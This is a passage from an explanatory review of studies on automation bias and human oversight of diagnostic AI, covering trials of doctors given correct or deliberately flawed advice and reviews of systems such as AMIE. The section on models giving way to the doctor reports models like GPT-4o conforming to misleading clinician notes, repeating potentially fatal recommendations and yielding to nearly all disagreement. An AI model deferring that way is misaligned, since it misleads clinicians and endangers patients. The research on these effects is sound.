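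Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. In trials, wrong advice from AI made doctors less accurate, even when they saw explanations or had been trained to use AI. But correct advice also helped them fix many of their errors, and in some studies they would have done better if they had overridden the AI less often.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

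Jabbour, who led the study of withheld predictions in the previous section, had earlier tested how biased predictions affect clinicians. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary AI model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. The trial included 457 clinicians in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. They assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure.

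About half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions. For the biased models, these highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have exposed the bias. But the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. A language model's written explanation may be even more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

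Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in summer 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The advice was error-free for one group and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other.

The physicians given error-free advice chose the correct leading diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

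The average covers all six cases, so if the flawed advice did harm only in the three cases with errors, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. But the comparison group had good advice, so part of the gap may be help that the group with flawed advice didn't get, rather than harm from the errors.

All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The training didn't fully protect them from the AI's errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

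AI advice can introduce more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Across 560 assessments with AI support, they corrected 29 mistaken judgements after right advice and abandoned 38 correct ones after wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make experts give in to wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

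These trials may also make reviewers more alert than they would be at work. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a 2026 trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about one in 44. A reviewer who has just seen 40 correct predictions has less reason to doubt the next one than a physician whose adviser is wrong half the time.

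### How many errors get past the reviewer?

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded the answers of 46 physicians in dermatology to 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after they saw an AI's answer. The AI system, built on Llama 4 Scout, also showed its sources, and the physicians could change their own answers.

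The table gives the study's error counts for when the AI was wrong and when it was right. The last row shows what would have happened if everyone had accepted the AI's answer.

| | Errors when the AI was wrong (92 decisions) | Errors when the AI was right (644 decisions) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's answer | 44 | 171 | 215 |
| Physicians after seeing it | 61 | 67 | 128 |
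| Accepting every AI answer | 92 | 0 | 92 |

The first column shows how well review works as a safeguard. For every 100 wrong AI answers, the physicians were also wrong about 48 times when they judged independently and about 66 times after they saw the AI's answer. Seeing the answer added about 18 errors. But most of the errors they made after seeing it were on questions they had already got wrong, so a reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI hasn't necessarily been misled by it.

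Independent reviewers miss more diagnoses when they have no list of options to choose from. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' and models' lists of possible diagnoses for the same written cases. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, a single physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, and five physicians together included it 55% to 65% of the time.

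Even those figures are optimistic, because a diagnosis on the physician's list doesn't correct anything until someone prefers it to the AI's answer.

### When overriding the AI adds errors

The same dermatology study also gives the best argument against relying on the reviewer. Physicians made 215 errors alone and 128 when they saw the AI's answer, but they would have made only 92 if they had accepted every AI answer.

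In 219 decisions, either the physicians' initial answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both. The AI was right in 171 of these (78%). After seeing its answer, the physicians were right in 141 (64%). To improve on the AI, they would have needed to be right in more than 78%.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, published in 2024, that had a similar result. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and those with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who used it gained little of its advantage.

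This doesn't mean hospitals should accept every AI answer. The dermatology questions came from public collections, which the model may have seen in training, and each had one correct option. On a rare disease, a model might be right in only 30% of its disagreements with a specialist. A specialist who picked the right side 64% of the time would then prevent many errors. A reviewer's value therefore depends on how accurate the AI is on that type of case, which a hospital may not know. Counting errors also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a misnamed rash.

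### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

If an AI's answer can anchor doctors, it seems safer for them to diagnose first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered first and could then revise their answers.

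| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. In the other group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physician saw the AI's analysis.

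This AI was usually right, so seeing its answer early should help. The trial wasn't designed to show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. A direct test would put the same deliberate errors into both workflows.

Doctors who diagnose a case before seeing the AI's answer may not stay independent of it, either. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then revised their answers after reading PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

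Doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing PULSE's output were about as accurate (48% to 56%) as those who had its output throughout (45% to 62%). PULSE alone scored 57%. But the doctors who went first ended up following PULSE more closely. The correlation between their results and PULSE's was 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the other group.

Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors who had the AI's output from the start treated it as one more source of information. A doctor who has already finished her own analysis may see only a choice between her answer and the AI's. The study included only 11 doctors, so the difference could also come from individual habits.

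Recording the doctor's first answer is useful whichever order turns out to be more accurate. Without it, nobody can tell whether she agreed with the AI independently or changed her mind to match it.

### Models that give way to the doctor

When the doctor goes first, the AI can anchor on the doctor's answers. In Everett's trial, physicians who went first pasted their own diagnoses into the system along with the case. Although the system was instructed to analyse the case independently, in a sample of these cases its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it wasn't given them. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent support.

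*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, March 2026) measured how a clinician's notes affected AI models' analyses of 61 difficult published cases. The study tested eight models with different reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version first analysed the case alone, then saw it again with a clinician's notes.

When the notes came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though some of the gain was probably copying. When the notes left it out, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The drop for GPT-5 was 10.4 points without extra reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points with it.

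The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps, some of which expert raters considered potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal recommendations at least once in 20 attempts, and GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 26%.

Making a model less likely to change its diagnosis creates another problem. After the models had chosen a diagnosis, Lopez and colleagues argued with them, sometimes for the correct answer and sometimes for a plausible wrong one.

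| Model | Was wrong, then accepted the correct diagnosis | Was right, then kept its diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26% | 94% |

GPT-4o yielded to nearly everyone who disagreed with it, so its agreement was very weak evidence that they were right. GPT-5 with more reasoning resisted bad arguments but also rejected most good ones. A doctor who spots the model's mistake therefore may not be able to persuade it, and its refusal to change its answer isn't evidence that she is wrong.

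Doctors can reduce the effect by admitting doubt. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash made the diagnoses that misleading notes had caused them to miss, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved. The models still benefited from expert notes. But a doctor who feels no doubt is the most likely to mislead a model, and she has no reason to add that statement.

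Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's analysis before the doctor's if the model tends to conform to the doctor's view. The system can hide that analysis until the doctor has recorded her own diagnosis, then show the two side by side. This keeps the doctor and the model from anchoring each other's first answers, though either may still give way when they compare.

### Why a mixed group can beat its best member

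Zöller and colleagues kept the answers independent and had a computer program combine them. They used 2,133 cases and more than 40,000 lists of diagnoses from an online platform for physicians. Five language models also produced lists for the same cases. The program gave a diagnosis more points the higher it appeared on a list and more weight to contributors with better records.

Suppose a doctor and two models each list two diagnoses, and all three lists have equal weight. A first choice earns 1 point and a second choice earns half a point. The doctor's first choice is heart failure, one model's is pneumonia and the other's is asthma, but all three lists have pulmonary embolism second. Pulmonary embolism wins with 1.5 points, although none of the three lists has it first. If both models had listed pneumonia first, pneumonia would have won with 2 points.

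The example shows why it matters that contributors make different mistakes. In the study, models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong. Adding one physician improved every model, including the four that were more accurate than the average physician. Mixed groups beat individual physicians, individual models, all-physician groups, and all-model groups.

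All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The best of them gained the least from adding physicians, so today's models may gain even less, depending on whether physicians can still solve the cases that newer models miss. The platform also chose cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues think the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary practice.

Getting five independent opinions on every patient would take too much staff time. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking another expert only when the first doctor and the models disagree, or when the doctor has little confidence. This would save time but would miss any case in which a confident doctor and the models agree on a wrong diagnosis.

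### When the AI takes the history

In the studies so far, the reviewer had the same case description as the AI. If the AI interviews the patient, the reviewer also depends on which questions the AI asked.

Google tested this with its medical dialogue system AMIE. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that interviews the patient but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. It writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician then reviews and edits both, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

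Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of them, compared with 53.3% for early-career physicians and 63.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same restrictions. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who were not used to these restrictions.

The reviewing physicians rarely improved AMIE's diagnoses. Independent raters judged that the physicians' edits made the diagnostic assessment better in about four of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. The physicians didn't know whether a note came from AMIE or a clinician, so distrust of AI can't explain the harmful edits. Reviewing took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but here it wasn't a reliable check on the diagnosis.

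AMIE covered only 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, though this was more than either group of clinicians covered. A reviewer who reads a fluent note may not notice that the rest are missing. To find out, she would have to check the note against the questions that should have been asked, or speak to the patient herself.

AMIE has also interviewed real patients. In Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues' *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 people chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if she saw a risk of harm, but never had to. The patient's own clinician then received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

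AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, according to the patients' records eight weeks later. Raters who didn't know the source found AMIE's and the clinicians' lists similar in quality, but judged the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

However, the clinicians could see AMIE's list before they made their own, and it may also have influenced the final diagnosis in the record. Agreement between these diagnoses is therefore weaker evidence than if each had been made separately. The study had no comparison group and excluded emergencies and mental health complaints. It shows that AMIE can take a history under close supervision, but not that clinicians would catch its mistakes.

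### What should the reviewer see?

A reviewer needs the raw findings, because an AI's summary can contain the error she is supposed to catch. In Everett's trial, the AI described a patient as having a fever when his temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. A physician noticed the error because she had the original case. The physicians who helped design AMIE's review screen also asked for the full transcript, and the final version shows it next to the note. Nobody has compared reviewers with and without the transcript, so the evidence for showing the transcript is mostly practical.

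The evidence for showing alternatives is somewhat better. Everett's system displayed the physician's and the AI's diagnoses together, with findings for and against each. Physicians using it scored seven to ten points higher than those without AI, whereas the 2024 trial had found almost no benefit from an ordinary chatbot on the same cases. But fewer of Everett's physicians were new to generative AI than those in the 2024 trial, and Everett's trial tested the whole system, so the display may not be the reason for the higher scores.

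In Chanda's study, physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. The researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the second group of questions may have been harder. Still, sources need more care, because a reviewer who sees them only for the AI's choice can't easily tell whether another diagnosis has equally good support.

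A list of unexplained findings would address premature closure most directly. For the patient with scurvy described earlier, the list would include his bleeding gums, which a nerve disorder doesn't explain. None of these trials tested such a list on its own. The best support comes from experiments in which doctors became modestly more accurate after writing down the findings that contradicted their first diagnosis. If an AI writes the list, it may leave out a finding that it has already explained away, so the reviewer would still need to check the list against the raw findings.
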